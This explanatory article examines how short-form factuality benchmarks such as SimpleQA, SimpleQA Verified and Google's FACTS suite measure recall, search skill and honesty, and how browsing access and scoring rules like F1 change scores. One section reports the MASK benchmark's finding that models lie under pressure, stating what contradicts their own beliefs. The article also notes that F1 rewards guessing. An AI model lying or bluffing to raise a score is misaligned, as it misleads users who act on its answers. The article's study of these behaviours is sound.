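# How browsing access changes what short-form factuality benchmarks measure

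## Short factual questions and the three abilities they can test

Short-form factuality is how often a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT) correctly answers factual questions that have one brief answer. A benchmark for it is a fixed set of such questions, with answers that a grader can check. The best known is SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in October 2024. A typical question asks who received a certain engineering award in 2010. At first, such tests measured what a model had retained from its training. Many models can now search the web and open pages while they answer, which changes what the same questions measure.

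Evaluators like short questions because the answers are easy to check. A biography written by a model may contain dozens of factual claims, and somebody has to check each of them. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen et al., 2024), the paper that introduced SimpleQA, avoids this problem by using only questions with a single, indisputable answer. Such questions need careful wording. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" has at least two good answers, Chicago and a law firm, so the question must ask which city or which company. A question about a television character's partner must name the season, or the answer will go out of date. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi et al., 2025), a suite of factuality tests from Google, also excludes yes/no questions because a model can guess the answers. A second language model can then grade each reply quickly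 by comparing it with the reference answer. The test is narrow, however, and Wei and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows whether a model that gives accurate short answers also writes accurate long ones.

SimpleQA's two main forerunners were TriviaQA (2017), a collection of quiz questions, and Natural Questions (2019), a collection of questions from web searches. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) described both as saturated, meaning that models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them.

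The older pair also supplied the first clear case of one set of questions testing both what a system remembers and how well it looks things up. Both datasets came with documents that might contain the answers, and a system could read or search them. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, gave only the questions, without the documents, to T5, a Google model with up to about 11 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts and in which a model stores what it has learned). They called the task closed-book question answering, after exams that don't allow notes. Their best model answered 35.2% of Natural Questions correctly from memory, compared with 41.5% for the best system in their comparison that looked up passages.

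Their paper also shows how loosely written questions can lead to grading errors. The three researchers inspected 150 T5 answers that the automatic grader had marked wrong on Natural Questions and found that only 62% were wrong. The rest were correct answers phrased differently from the key, correct answers missing from the key, or replies to questions that nobody could answer without knowing when the user had asked them. The single-answer rule is meant to prevent most of these errors.

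*Closed-book* now means that the model answers from memory, without search or other tools. *Browsing access* means that it can query a search engine and open pages while it answers. In a setup between these two, the experimenter gives the model a passage that contains the answer. *NanoKnow* (2026) reports such an experiment on a family of small models, using questions from Natural Questions and from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. Every model did much better with the passage, though the relative gain shrank, on average, as the models grew and memorised more. This setup tests whether a model can read the passage but not whether it can find it, which is much of the work with browsing access.

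### Recall, search skill and honesty

*Recall* is producing a fact that training stored in the model's parameters (researchers call such facts parametric knowledge). A wrong closed-book answer doesn't prove that the fact is missing, because a model can fail to recall a fact it has stored. *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon, Yona and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as encoded if the model could fill in the missing piece when given a context like the one in which the fact would have appeared during training. The model was then asked about the fact in plain questions, differently worded and in both directions (from A to B and from B to A). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts, yet failed to recall 26–34% of them directly. When the models could write out intermediate text before answering, the failures fell to 11–12%. Wikipedia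 is about the most favourable source for such a test, since developers train on it so heavily, and the encoding figure may well be lower for facts from obscure websites. Still, a closed-book score evidently measures what a model can recall under the conditions of the test, which is less than what it has stored.

*Search skill* is the ability to find, select and use evidence that the model did not already have. A model can fail at any one of these steps by writing a poor query, opening the wrong page, or misreading the right one.

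*Honesty* means asserting only what the model has grounds to believe, and saying so when it lacks those grounds. Its most visible sign in a benchmark is *abstention*, a reply that declines to commit to an answer, which graders label "not attempted" or "hedged". Honesty depends on the other two abilities, because a model's grounds consist of what it can recall and what it has found. "I don't know" may therefore be a dishonest reply if the model has already recalled or found the answer.

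### One question under both kinds of access

OpenAI's example question shows how the three abilities differ. It asks which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's football World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst, a substitute who scored in the 83rd minute and again in the eleventh minute of stoppage time. The match ended 2–2 and Argentina won on penalties. The question needs the qualifier "open-play" because three Dutch players scored in the shoot-out, so more than one answer would be defensible without it.

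Suppose first that the model has no tools. If it answers "Wout Weghorst", it has either recalled the fact or guessed correctly. A model that only vaguely remembers the Dutch squad could name a forward and occasionally be right, but it would hardly ever guess an exact date. "Virgil van Dijk", which OpenAI gives as a sample wrong answer, looks like the same sort of guess, since he was the captain and an obvious name to guess. From that wrong answer alone, an evaluator cannot tell whether the model never encoded the scorer or encoded him but failed to retrieve him.

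With browsing on, a model can answer the question with one search and one page, because the summary at the top of Sky Sports' match report, *Netherlands vs Argentina* (2022), names Weghorst as the scorer of two late goals. (BrowseComp, a later OpenAI benchmark, consists of questions written so that this does not work.) A correct reply may therefore show only that the model can copy a name from a match report. It may not show even that, because a model that already knew the name could have skipped the search or used it only to confirm the answer. A wrong reply is more informative. The two countries had met at five earlier World Cups, including a 1998 quarter-final that the Dutch won 2–1. A model that opens a report of that match will give the wrong scorers because it chose the wrong evidence.

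Short factual questions test honesty when the model can neither recall the answer nor find it by searching. A model without tools is easily left in this position, and if it cannot recall the scorer, it should say so. OpenAI also lists as "not attempted" a reply that tells the user to browse the internet for the answer. That is sensible advice from a model without tools, but a model with a search engine that gives the same reply is declining to do a quick search. The reply still contains no falsehood, but the evaluator learns something about the model's willingness to search and very little about its honesty.

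To test a model's honesty with browsing on, an evaluator needs a question that the available pages do not answer, or a search tool that returns nothing useful. A question about Weghorst's goals would not work, because any report of the match mentions them. If the question were which Dutch player stepped off the team bus first, a search would probably find nothing, and the honest reply would be that the model had searched and could not find the answer.

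### False answers and dishonest ones

"Virgil van Dijk" is a false answer, but the reply alone does not show whether it is dishonest, because that depends on what information the model had. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) builds a test around this distinction. It defines a lie as a statement that differs from what the model believes and that the model makes intending someone to accept it as true. Inaccuracy is a mismatch between the model's belief and the facts. "Belief" is a contentious word to use of software, and the paper uses it only to mean the answer the model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a falsehood.

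The researchers ask the model for a fact several times in neutral terms and record its belief. They also put the model in a situation that rewards a false statement, such as drafting publicity for a client whom the truth would embarrass, and record its statement. They measure honesty by comparing the statement with the belief, and accuracy by comparing the belief with the truth.

Applied to the football question, this separates three cases in which a model answers van Dijk. A model that names him every time, both under neutral questioning and under pressure, is wrong but honest. A model that names Weghorst when asked neutrally, but van Dijk when writing copy for van Dijk's sponsor, is lying. In the third case, the model's neutral answers vary from player to player, yet it states flatly that van Dijk scored. Ren and colleagues would record no belief there and hence no lie. The model still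 fails on the wider definition of honesty given above, because it asserts something for which it has no grounds. If it named Weghorst in the same way, the claim would be just as groundless, but any accuracy score would count it as correct.

Across the 27 models they tested, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and, if anything, less honest (−0.60). In the ten models for which they list lying rates, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. These models date from early 2025 or before and were deliberately put under pressure, so the rates are weak evidence of how a current model behaves when someone asks it a plain question about football. The results still show that accuracy and honesty can move in opposite directions, so a rising score on a factuality benchmark is not by itself evidence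 that models have become more honest.

### The item, the model's memory and the tools

What an item measures depends on the item, the model's memory and its tools together. Argentina and the Netherlands played their match on 9 December 2022, so a model whose training text stops that summer cannot recall the scorer. Without tools, it could answer correctly only by luck, and the honest reply is to abstain. If it can browse, a correct answer comes from search. For a model trained on text from 2023, the same question tests recall, and browsing may add nothing.

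Cheng and colleagues, whose suite includes a search test, point out that a question is certain to require search only if the information is missing from the model's training data and present in the search results. Models have different training data and cutoff dates, so no single set of questions can meet this condition for all of them. The team settled for questions that are hard to answer from memory, either because they concern obscure subjects or because they chain several facts together, and discarded those that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly without searching. This filter is reasonable, but another model may well remember some of the answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash did not.

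The suite has separate closed-book and search tests, which rank models quite differently. The table shows results for three models from late 2025 or earlier, as percentages of all questions. Subtracting the other two columns from 100 gives the share of wrong closed-book answers.

| Model | Closed-book: correct | Closed-book: abstained | Closed-book: wrong | Search: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
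| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 1.9 | 34.9 | 63.9 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.5 | 14.0 | 55.5 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 67.6 | 16.4 | 67.9 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro has by far the best closed-book score of the three and the worst score with search. The two tests use different questions, so subtracting one score from the other does not give the benefit of browsing. GPT-5 mini scored only 16.0 on the closed-book test, but it also gave the fewest wrong answers because it declined to answer two-thirds of the questions. Its score reflects both weak recall and considerable caution, and readers can't separate the two from that figure alone. The abilities also improve at different rates. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than its predecessor on the search test and 35% fewer on the closed-book test.

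Readers therefore can't tell what a score means from the benchmark's name alone. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned-up selection of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, report near-perfect results once models have tools, and conclude that their set should be used only to measure recall. The technical report *Thomson* (2026) lists the set as a test without tools, in which the model must either answer correctly or state its uncertainty. But *EffGen* (2026), a paper on small models that act as agents, presents SimpleQA as a web-search exercise that typically takes one search and one extraction. Its sample question asks for the capital of Australia and lists web search as a required tool, though many models could answer "Canberra" without searching.

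## What a closed-book score measures

OpenAI's first SimpleQA scores were closed-book. Reading such a score as the share of the facts that a model knows is roughly right for a model that answers every question, but badly wrong for one that often declines to answer. The size of the error depends on which questions are in the set and how the scoring treats a model that declines.

### How OpenAI chose the questions

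To build SimpleQA, OpenAI hired AI trainers to browse the web and write short questions, each with a link to a page that supported the answer. A person had therefore already found every answer online, which helps explain why the set is so easy for a model with a search engine. Trainers could not add "as of 2023" to a question to keep its answer from going out of date, a fix that Wei and colleagues thought contrived. All questions had to be answerable by the end of 2023, so that models with later training data would have no advantage.

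The questions also had to be hard. After drafting a question, a trainer graded answers to it from four OpenAI models. If none of the four was wrong, the trainer had to write a different question. For most of the work, all four models were versions of GPT-4, but towards the end the team replaced one with GPT-3.5 to allow slightly easier questions that would help distinguish smaller models. In its announcement, OpenAI described the rule more loosely, saying that most questions had to make GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 hallucinate, which means state something false as if it were true.

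This filter required only one of the four replies to be wrong. If all four models said that they did not know, the trainer had to drop the question. SimpleQA thus leans towards questions that draw wrong answers, and a model's share of wrong answers on it is a poor guide to how often that model errs in ordinary use. The filter could also have been unfair to OpenAI's own models, so Wei and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude models as a check. These did not score very highly either. The best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 28.9% of the questions correctly and declined 35%.

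A second trainer then answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer, and judged whether the question had only one answer and whether that answer would stay the same. The team kept a question only if the two answers matched and the trainers' sources came from at least two different websites. That left 4,326 questions, and the team estimates that about 3% of them are faulty. Roughly a third of the answers are dates and a quarter are people. Wikipedia is among the sources for about 3,500 of them.

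### Correct, incorrect and not attempted

SimpleQA's grader, a ChatGPT model, gives each reply one of three marks. A reply is *correct* if it contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it, and *incorrect* if it contradicts the reference answer in any way. A reply that neither gives the full answer nor contradicts it, such as "I don't know" or advice to browse the web, is *not attempted*.

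The grader's instructions illustrate borderline cases with a question asking for the names of Barack Obama's children, Malia and Sasha. The grader should mark a reply correct if it says that most people would answer Malia and Sasha but that the model isn't sure. A reply that one child may be called James is incorrect, however tentative the wording. "Malia" alone is also incorrect, but a reply that names Malia and admits to not knowing the other name is graded "not attempted".

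Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with the grader on only two. They did not study the grader formally, and a later team found more problems with it.

### From 4,326 questions to 1,000

That team was Haas and colleagues at Google. Their SimpleQA Verified (2025) is now the usual version of the test for measuring recall. They removed more than three-quarters of the original questions. The table shows how many questions were left after each step and the F1 score that Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's leading model, would have got on them. The next subsection explains F1.

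| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro, F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Allow only one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove questions with similar meaning | 2,871 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions with similar wording | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Respect publishers' restrictions on AI crawlers | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance answer types and topics | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Remove non-numeric questions whose sources conflict | 1,117 | 56.1 |
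| Remove numeric questions whose sources conflict | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accept a range of values for numeric answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Remove the easiest questions | 1,000 | 55.6 |

The first three cuts deal with repetition. SimpleQA had 119 questions (2.7% of the set) about when Colombian municipalities were founded, eight about the codes of regional transport offices in India, and seven that asked for the season and episode of an event in *South Park*. Haas and colleagues suspect that each batch came from a single trainer responding to the incentives of the work. Such batches distort a score, because a model that had learned one good list of the Colombian founding dates could gain up to 2.7 points.

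In the crawler step, the team removed the 809 questions whose source sites had restricted how Google, OpenAI or Anthropic could use their pages, regardless of whether the questions had errors. Many websites carry a file that sets out such restrictions, for instance on training models. Removing these questions may also have made the set a fairer test of recall, since a developer that honours the restriction does not train on those pages.

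Dates made up 32.8% of the answers in SimpleQA. Balancing reduced their share to 22% in the new set, according to Epoch AI (2026), a research institute that runs the benchmark independently. The team then used models with search to look for conflicts among sources. They corrected some answers, removed 101 questions that were ambiguous or had more than one defensible answer, and removed another 44 because the sources gave numbers more than 5% away from the reference answer.

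The grading of numeric answers also had to change, because the original grader required numbers to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer. One model gave 2,111,532 as the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and the grader marked it incorrect because the reference answer was 46 higher, at 2,111,578. The new version includes an acceptable range in each numeric reference answer. Counts up to 50 must still match exactly, medium-sized quantities have a margin of about 1%, and those above 10,000 have a margin of about 5%. This change alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 1.9 points without removing any questions.

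To find other weak spots, the team had the old grader mark each reply ten times, with its randomness turned up, and read the replies whose marks varied most. Some of these added correct but unrequested detail, and others hedged. Under the new instructions, the grader judges only the part of a reply that answers the question. If a reply lists several candidates and settles on one, the grader judges that one. If it never settles, it counts as not attempted, whereas the old instructions gave a list of alternative names for the Obama children as an example of an incorrect answer. A model still gets no credit for listing names without choosing one, but the list no longer counts as a wrong answer, so wrong-answer rates from the two graders are not quite comparable.

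The absolute level of a closed-book score depends partly on choices made by the people who build the test. Corrections raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0 to 58.4, but the team then removed 73 of the easier questions to leave room for future models to improve, which brought the score back down. The model scored 55.6 on the final set, close to its 55.1 on the original.

When choosing among similar questions, the team preferred one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong, so these three models defined what counted as "hard". GPT-4o's F1 is 3.5 points lower on the new set than on the old one, and the two Claude models in the results, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, score 4.0 and 4.4 points lower. A likely reason is that the filter favored questions that exposed gaps in GPT-4o's knowledge and gaps that the newer Claude models share with their predecessor. Google's newer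 models don't fit this pattern, because their scores did not fall significantly. Still, the filter may explain part of a three- or four-point difference between models from different companies.

### Accuracy, attempted accuracy and F1

The grades yield three common scores. *Accuracy* is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly. *Attempted accuracy* is the share it answered correctly among those it tried to answer. *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that stays close to the lower figure:

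F1 = 2 × accuracy × attempted accuracy ÷ (accuracy + attempted accuracy)

If c is the number of correct answers, i the number of incorrect ones and n the number not attempted, this simplifies to

F1 = 2c ÷ (2c + 2i + n)

A wrong answer counts twice in the denominator of F1 and an abstention counts once, so F1 penalises a wrong answer only slightly more than an abstention.

The next table shows what this meant for five of the models that Haas and colleagues tested without tools in 2025. The last column gives the wrong-answer rate, which is the share of questions attempted minus the accuracy.

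| Model | Accuracy (%) | Attempted accuracy (%) | F1 (%) | Not attempted (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 55.9 | 55.6 | 1.1 | 43.6 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 53.8 | 52.3 | 5.4 | 43.7 |
| GPT-4o | 34.4 | 35.5 | 34.9 | 3.0 | 62.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 54.1 | 28.3 | 64.5 | 16.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 17.3 | 42.8 | 24.6 | 59.6 | 23.1 |

Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 19.2% of all questions and 54.1% of those it tried. The harmonic mean of these two figures is 28.3, compared with 34.9 for GPT-4o, so GPT-4o ranks higher. But GPT-4o tried 97.0% of the questions and got 34.4% of all questions right, so it gave a wrong answer to 62.6% of them. Opus 4 tried only 35.5% and gave a wrong answer to 16.3% of all questions, which made it much safer for anyone who might act on the answers.

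Attempted accuracy has the opposite fault. Opus 4 beats GPT-5 on that measure and comes close to Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Gemini answered almost three times as many questions correctly. A model could score 100% by answering one question correctly and declining the rest.

The F1 figures do not establish that GPT-4o could recall more than Opus 4. Opus 4 declined 64.5% of the questions. If it had guessed at all of these and got a quarter right, its F1 would have been about 35, slightly above GPT-4o's, and it would have answered about 65% of the whole set wrongly. Its actual accuracy on the declined questions is unknown because it gave no answers to grade.

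F1 also rewards some guesses that are more likely to be wrong than right. Wei and colleagues prove that a guess with a better than even chance of being correct always raises the expected F1, a point they credit to Adam Kalai of OpenAI, but the threshold is lower than that. Suppose a model guesses at one question it would otherwise have declined, with probability p of being right. The denominator grows by one, and the numerator grows by two if the guess is right. If c is the number of correct answers and D the denominator before the guess, the expected score is (2c + 2p) ÷ (D + 1), which exceeds 2c ÷ D whenever p is greater than c ÷ D, or half the current F1. For Opus 4 that threshold is about 14%, so it could have raised its expected score by guessing at questions where it had a one in six chance of being right.

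A closed-book score reflects both what a model can recall and how willing it is to guess. In the first SimpleQA results, two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and o1-mini, answered 8.6% and 8.1% of the questions correctly, so neither could recall much. But GPT-4o mini declined to answer only 0.9% of the questions and got 90.5% wrong, while o1-mini declined 28.5% and got 63.4% wrong. Their F-scores, 8.6 and 9.4, barely reflect this difference. OpenAI trained the o1 models to reason at length before answering, and it suggests that this reasoning may help them notice when they do not know something.

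A model's willingness to guess depends on how well it can judge its chance of being right and how high that chance must be before it answers. Wei and colleagues tested models' judgment in two ways. When they asked models to state their confidence as a percentage, higher confidence went with higher accuracy, but the models were consistently overconfident. They also asked a model each question 100 times and compared how often it gave its most common answer with how often that answer was right. For o1-preview, the larger of the two o1 models, the two figures roughly agreed. How often a model repeats an answer may therefore be a better guide to what it knows than the confidence it states.

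### Asking every model to guess

An evaluator who wants to measure recall can try to remove differences in models' willingness to guess, as Epoch AI has done since 27 August 2026. Until then, it gave models only the question, and some declined to answer far more often than others. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the 1,000 questions, so its accuracy could not have exceeded 18%, however much it knew. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%.

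Epoch now adds a short instruction telling the model that this is a guessing game, that wrong answers carry no penalty, and that it should give its best guess. It chose the wording after testing nine candidates and the bare question on 12 models. Among the models it re-evaluated, the average share of questions they declined to answer fell from 15% to under 1%. Epoch withdrew its older scores because they were no longer comparable, and now reports plain accuracy instead of F1.

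The new figures should be a better comparison of recall, apart from some lucky guesses, but they do not show whether a model would have admitted ignorance. Users do not usually tell a chatbot that wrong answers are welcome, so the bare-question results were closer to what they see. Readers of a closed-book score need to know which of the two prompts produced it.

Among models that answer nearly every question, size explains much of the remaining difference in scores. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the original SimpleQA correctly, more than four times as many as GPT-4o mini. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses this relationship to estimate the size of models whose developers keep it secret. It argues that each parameter can hold only a limited number of bits, so storing a given body of facts takes a minimum number of parameters. A small model of 2026 may match a model of 2023 ten times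 its size on exam-style tests, but according to the paper, the number of parameters needed to store obscure facts has not fallen in this way. The method plots factual scores against size for models with published parameter counts, then reads off the size that matches the score of a model whose size is unknown. The estimates are coarse, with an uncertainty of about a factor of three. The method would also underestimate the size of a model that declined most of the questions.

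How much a model can recall also depends on which facts the test asks for. SimpleQA's questions reflect what its trainers came across and found to be hard for GPT-4. For the closed-book part of their suite, Cheng and colleagues started from questions that interested many users and kept the ones that were difficult for models. They also required that Wikipedia, a common source of training data, support every answer. A failure on their test is therefore more likely to be a failure of recall, whereas a model may fail on an obscure SimpleQA question because the fact was never in its training data.

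### Closed-book scores in 2026

The models in the 2025 table are now several generations old. By December 2025, Google DeepMind reported 72.1% accuracy on SimpleQA Verified for Gemini 3 Pro, against 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro already answered nearly every question, so most of the gain must come from better recall rather than a greater willingness to guess.

Anthropic's 2026 results come from a different closed-book test, AA-Omniscience, which the company Artificial Analysis created to cover 41 topics. Its main score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, with abstentions counting as zero. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, gives a net score of 0.49 on the public questions, higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Accuracy was 11% higher and the hallucination rate was 6% higher. If both are percentage points, Opus 5 got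 11 more questions per hundred right and 6 more wrong, so it answered 17 more than Opus 4.8. Elsewhere in its testing, Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

The same thing happened with the next release, Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for that model, it declines closed-book questions less often than Mythos 5 and gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones. It would count as an improvement by plain accuracy, but its net score is slightly lower, a difference within the margin of error.

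News reports about AA-Omniscience often quote a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model failed to answer correctly. The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* reported a record for xAI's Grok 4.20, which avoided a false answer on 78% of the questions it didn't get right, although it was well behind the leading models in general ability. The Decoder gives Opus 5 a hallucination rate of 50%. This means that when Opus 5 didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer about half the time and otherwise declined, not that half of all its answers were false. The same calculation on the 2025 figures above gives about 95% for GPT-4o and 20% for Claude Opus 4.

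More recently, Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads a revised version of the test with 54 on a scale from −100 to +100. A model could score 54 by answering every question and getting 77% right and 23% wrong, or by answering 54% correctly and declining the rest. The first model can recall far more, but it also states falsehoods, which the second never does.

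## What changes when browsing is switched on

NVIDIA, which hosts other companies' models, lists two SimpleQA scores for DeepSeek's R1-0528. The model scored 27.8% closed-book and 92.3% in a run where it could search the web. The second score appears on NVIDIA's page for a later DeepSeek model.

### Why search solves most of SimpleQA

Two of OpenAI's trainers had already found every SimpleQA answer online, and the difficulty filter tested only what models could recall. Nobody checked how hard the answers were to look up. One question asks for the day the American record industry certified Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* Gold. Few models are likely to have retained that date, but the question names the singer, the album and the award, which should be enough for a search engine. The rule that every question must have a single answer also makes searching easier, because the details that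 rule out a second answer make the query more precise.

Haas and colleagues reserve SimpleQA Verified for measuring recall because models with tools score near-perfectly on it, but they give no figure for those scores. Results on the original SimpleQA suggest how high they are. Tavily, a company that sells search to AI developers, reports that GPT-4.1 scored 93.3% with Tavily's search results, about 52 points above the baseline. The system did not refine its searches based on what it had found, so a single round of searching is apparently enough for more than nine questions in ten. The figure is a vendor's own, though it is close to what several model developers report.

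### The same model with and without search

A model's *tool gain* is its score with browsing minus its closed-book score on the same questions. The table below gives seven examples. For the two GPT-4o models, the closed-book scores come from Wei and colleagues and the search scores come from OpenAI's *New tools for building agents* (2025). These two comparisons are imperfect because OpenAI had trained the search versions further for the task.

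The last four rows come from a true paired test. Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, put 783 factual questions to four models with search off and again with search on. The results come from a revised version of the paper, with experiments run in August 2026. All the facts date from before May 2024, so in principle the models could have answered from memory. With search on, each model could search up to twice per question but didn't have to.

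| Model | Questions | Closed-book (%) | With search (%) | Tool gain (points) | Share of closed-book misses recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | SimpleQA | 38.2 | 90 | 52 | 84 |
| GPT-4o mini | SimpleQA | 8.6 | 88 | 79 | 87 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | SimpleQA | 27.8 | 92.3 | 64.5 | 89 |
| GPT-5 | Kale's set | 75.5 | 90.7 | 15.2 | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kale's set | 73.1 | 86.8 | 13.7 | 51 |
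| GPT-5 mini | Kale's set | 52.3 | 84.6 | 32.3 | 68 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Kale's set | 41.4 | 74.7 | 33.3 | 57 |

The last column is the tool gain divided by the share of questions the model missed closed-book. It is a net figure, since search can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. GPT-5 has a much smaller tool gain than Claude Haiku 4.5 only because it missed fewer questions closed-book. It recovered a slightly larger share of its misses.

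Simple arithmetic explains why search brings models closer together. Suppose a model answers a share r of the questions from memory, and search rescues a share s of the rest without spoiling any answers. Its score with browsing is then

r + (1 − r) × s

If search corrects the same share s of two models' misses, their accuracy with search will differ by (r₁ − r₂) × (1 − s), where r₁ and r₂ are their recall without search. When s is 85%, a 30-point gap in recall shrinks to 4.5 points. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were about 30 points apart closed-book and 2 points apart with search.

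Braintrust's *You.com vs built-in web search* (2026) shows the same effect in newer models. Braintrust tested four models on 1,329 questions about 2025 news events. Without search, their accuracy ranged from 2.8% for GLM-5.2 to 50.7% for GPT-5.6 Terra. When all four used You.com's search tool, the range was 79.2% to 84.8%. DeepSeek V4 Flash was almost 17 points behind Claude Sonnet 5 without search and about a point ahead with the tool. The comparison presents You.com favourably, so its conclusions about rival search tools call for some caution, but the models' convergence does not depend on them.

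The same experiment shows that the gain from search depends partly on the questions. For GPT-5.6 Terra, search added 53 points on events eight or nine months old but only 18 on events 14 to 16 months old. The search tool was the same, but the model had learned more about the older events in training. The gain on a news benchmark can therefore shrink just because nobody has updated its questions.

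Search does not always bring models' scores closer together, because some models fail to search when they need to or fail to use what they find. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) tested five models on questions outside their knowledge. Without search, they scored between 19% and 39%, largely because they often abstained. Search raised GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast to 83% and Gemini 2.5 Flash to 59%, but Mistral Small and Claude 3.5 Haiku gained little or nothing. One cause was that models chose the option "not enough information" without calling the search tool. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the test set-up and the vendor's tool may partly explain the result, according to the paper.

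*Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) found that search widened the gap between models on tests that count an out-of-date answer as an error. The models' closed-book scores were close, but search added 27.0 points for the small model Qwen3-8B and 42.1 for the much larger gpt-oss-120b. In terms of the formula, the models had nearly equal r but different s. Some short questions are also chosen to be hard to answer with search, such as those Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected in *SEALQA* because the search results conflict or do not help.

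### What the last few errors mean

When a system answers more than 90% of SimpleQA correctly, faults in the benchmark account for a good part of what it misses. OpenAI estimated the number of faulty questions by having a third trainer answer 1,000 of them, chosen at random. The automatic grader accepted 944 of the answers and rejected 56, which the researchers then examined by hand:

- In 15 cases the grader had made a mistake and the trainer was right.
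- In 7 the trainer had given only part of the answer, such as the year when the question asked for the month as well.
- In 6 the trainer had contradicted the source they cited.
- In the other 28 the question or its reference answer was at fault.

The last group is 2.8% of the sample, which OpenAI rounds to 3%. Some of these questions were ambiguous and some had more than one right answer. John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, for example, appeared at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015. For others, reputable sources disagreed. History.com and Wikipedia, for instance, give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve.

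An error rate of 3% would mean about 130 faulty questions out of 4,326. With a sample of 1,000, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 77 to 165. The true number could also be higher, because the researchers examined only the rejected answers, and a question would have passed if all three trainers had relied on the same mistaken page. Haas and colleagues checked 1,218 of the questions against several sources and removed 145, or 12%. But they had already favoured questions that three leading models got wrong, which are probably more likely to be faulty. The rate for the full set is likely to be well below 12%, but 3% may be too low.

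A system with 95% accuracy misses about 216 questions. If these include all 130 faulty ones, only 86 of the misses are the system's own errors. Some faulty questions may be marked correct, however, because a system that finds the same page as the trainer will repeat the reference answer even if it is wrong. Better searching can lower the score on faulty questions, since a system that finds both dates for Nixon's retirement and prefers the one that differs from the reference answer, or declines to choose, gets no credit.

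The grader also wrongly rejected 15 of the third trainer's correct answers, and at that rate it would reject about 65 over the whole set. Together with the faulty questions, these errors could lower a flawless searcher's score to about 95.7%, compared with the trainer's 94.4%. DeepSeek reports 96.8% for its V3.1-Terminus model, or 138 misses, which is close to the estimated number of faulty questions.

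Small differences between top scores are therefore weak evidence of differences in search ability. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and V3.1 scored 92.3% and 93.4%, a difference of about 48 questions, but on BrowseComp, OpenAI's harder test, they scored 8.9% and 30.0%. The rise from 93.4% for V3.1 to 96.8% for V3.1-Terminus is too large to be chance, but we cannot tell from the scores alone how much of it came from better searching and how much from closer agreement with the answer key.

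### Separate tests for memory and search

The closed-book set in Google's FACTS suite, FACTS Parametric, has 2,104 questions, half of them private to make it harder for developers to tune their models to the test. Cheng and colleagues started with questions of wide interest and picked those on the least common topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed answers using search, and the team kept the questions whose answers Wikipedia supported. From these, they kept only the questions that five open-weight models all got wrong when answering from memory. Three people then checked each remaining question. One question is who played the harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files* (Tommy Morgan).

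FACTS Parametric used open-weight models to filter its questions so that the filter would not disadvantage any commercial model on the leaderboard. Before the filtering began, a model with search had already found an answer to every question, so a model with browsing would presumably answer most of the benchmark correctly, as it does on SimpleQA.

FACTS Search has 1,884 questions in four groups:

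| Group | Questions | How the team made them |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Tail | 328 | People wrote questions that a single search would not readily answer and that Gemini 1.5 failed even with search |
| Wiki Two-Hop | 932 | The team took questions about obscure subjects from Wikipedia and replaced the subject's name with a description |
| Wiki Multi-Doc | 268 | Gemini wrote questions that draw on several Wikipedia pages, and the team dropped those that Gemini could answer with search |
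| KG Hops | 356 | The team chained together queries to Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, films and other things |

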